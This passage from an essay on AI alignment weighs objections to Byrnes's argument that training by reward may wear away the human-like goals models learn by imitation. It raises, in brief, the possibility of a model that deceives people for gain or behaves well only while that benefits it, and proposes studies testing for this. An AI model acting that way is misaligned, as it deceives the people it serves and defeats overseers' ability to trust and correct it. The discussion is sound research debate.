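Commenters on the February essay raise two better objections than pointing to how nice the models are. First, training by reward is a growing share of how developers build models, so evidence from older models that imitation accounts for nearly all of their abilities may soon be out of date. Second, a system that begins by imitating people may keep human-like goals when it later learns to pursue results, so imitation would have provided a substitute for category B. Language models have also continued to improve since Byrnes wrote the essay, including at original mathematics, which makes it harder to argue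 that they can only go a small step beyond their training data.

The sealed-world argument is also less decisive than it looks. Humans spent thousands of years choosing which ideas to keep by pursuing results, and they didn't lose their social instincts. Byrnes would answer that evolution fixed those instincts in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where learning couldn't erase them, while a language model's considerate habits are in the same connections that further training changes. That is a real difference, and researchers can study whether it matters by rewarding models more and more heavily for results and checking how the models treat people when they could gain by deceiving them. A writer who interviewed Byrnes in 2026 sought him out after noticing that the latest version of Claude Code, a programming assistant, had become much more capable and was still friendly and willing to accept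 correction. One user's impression can't rule out a model that behaves well only while that benefits it, but it is some evidence against the idea that training for results quickly wears away what a model has learned from human writing.
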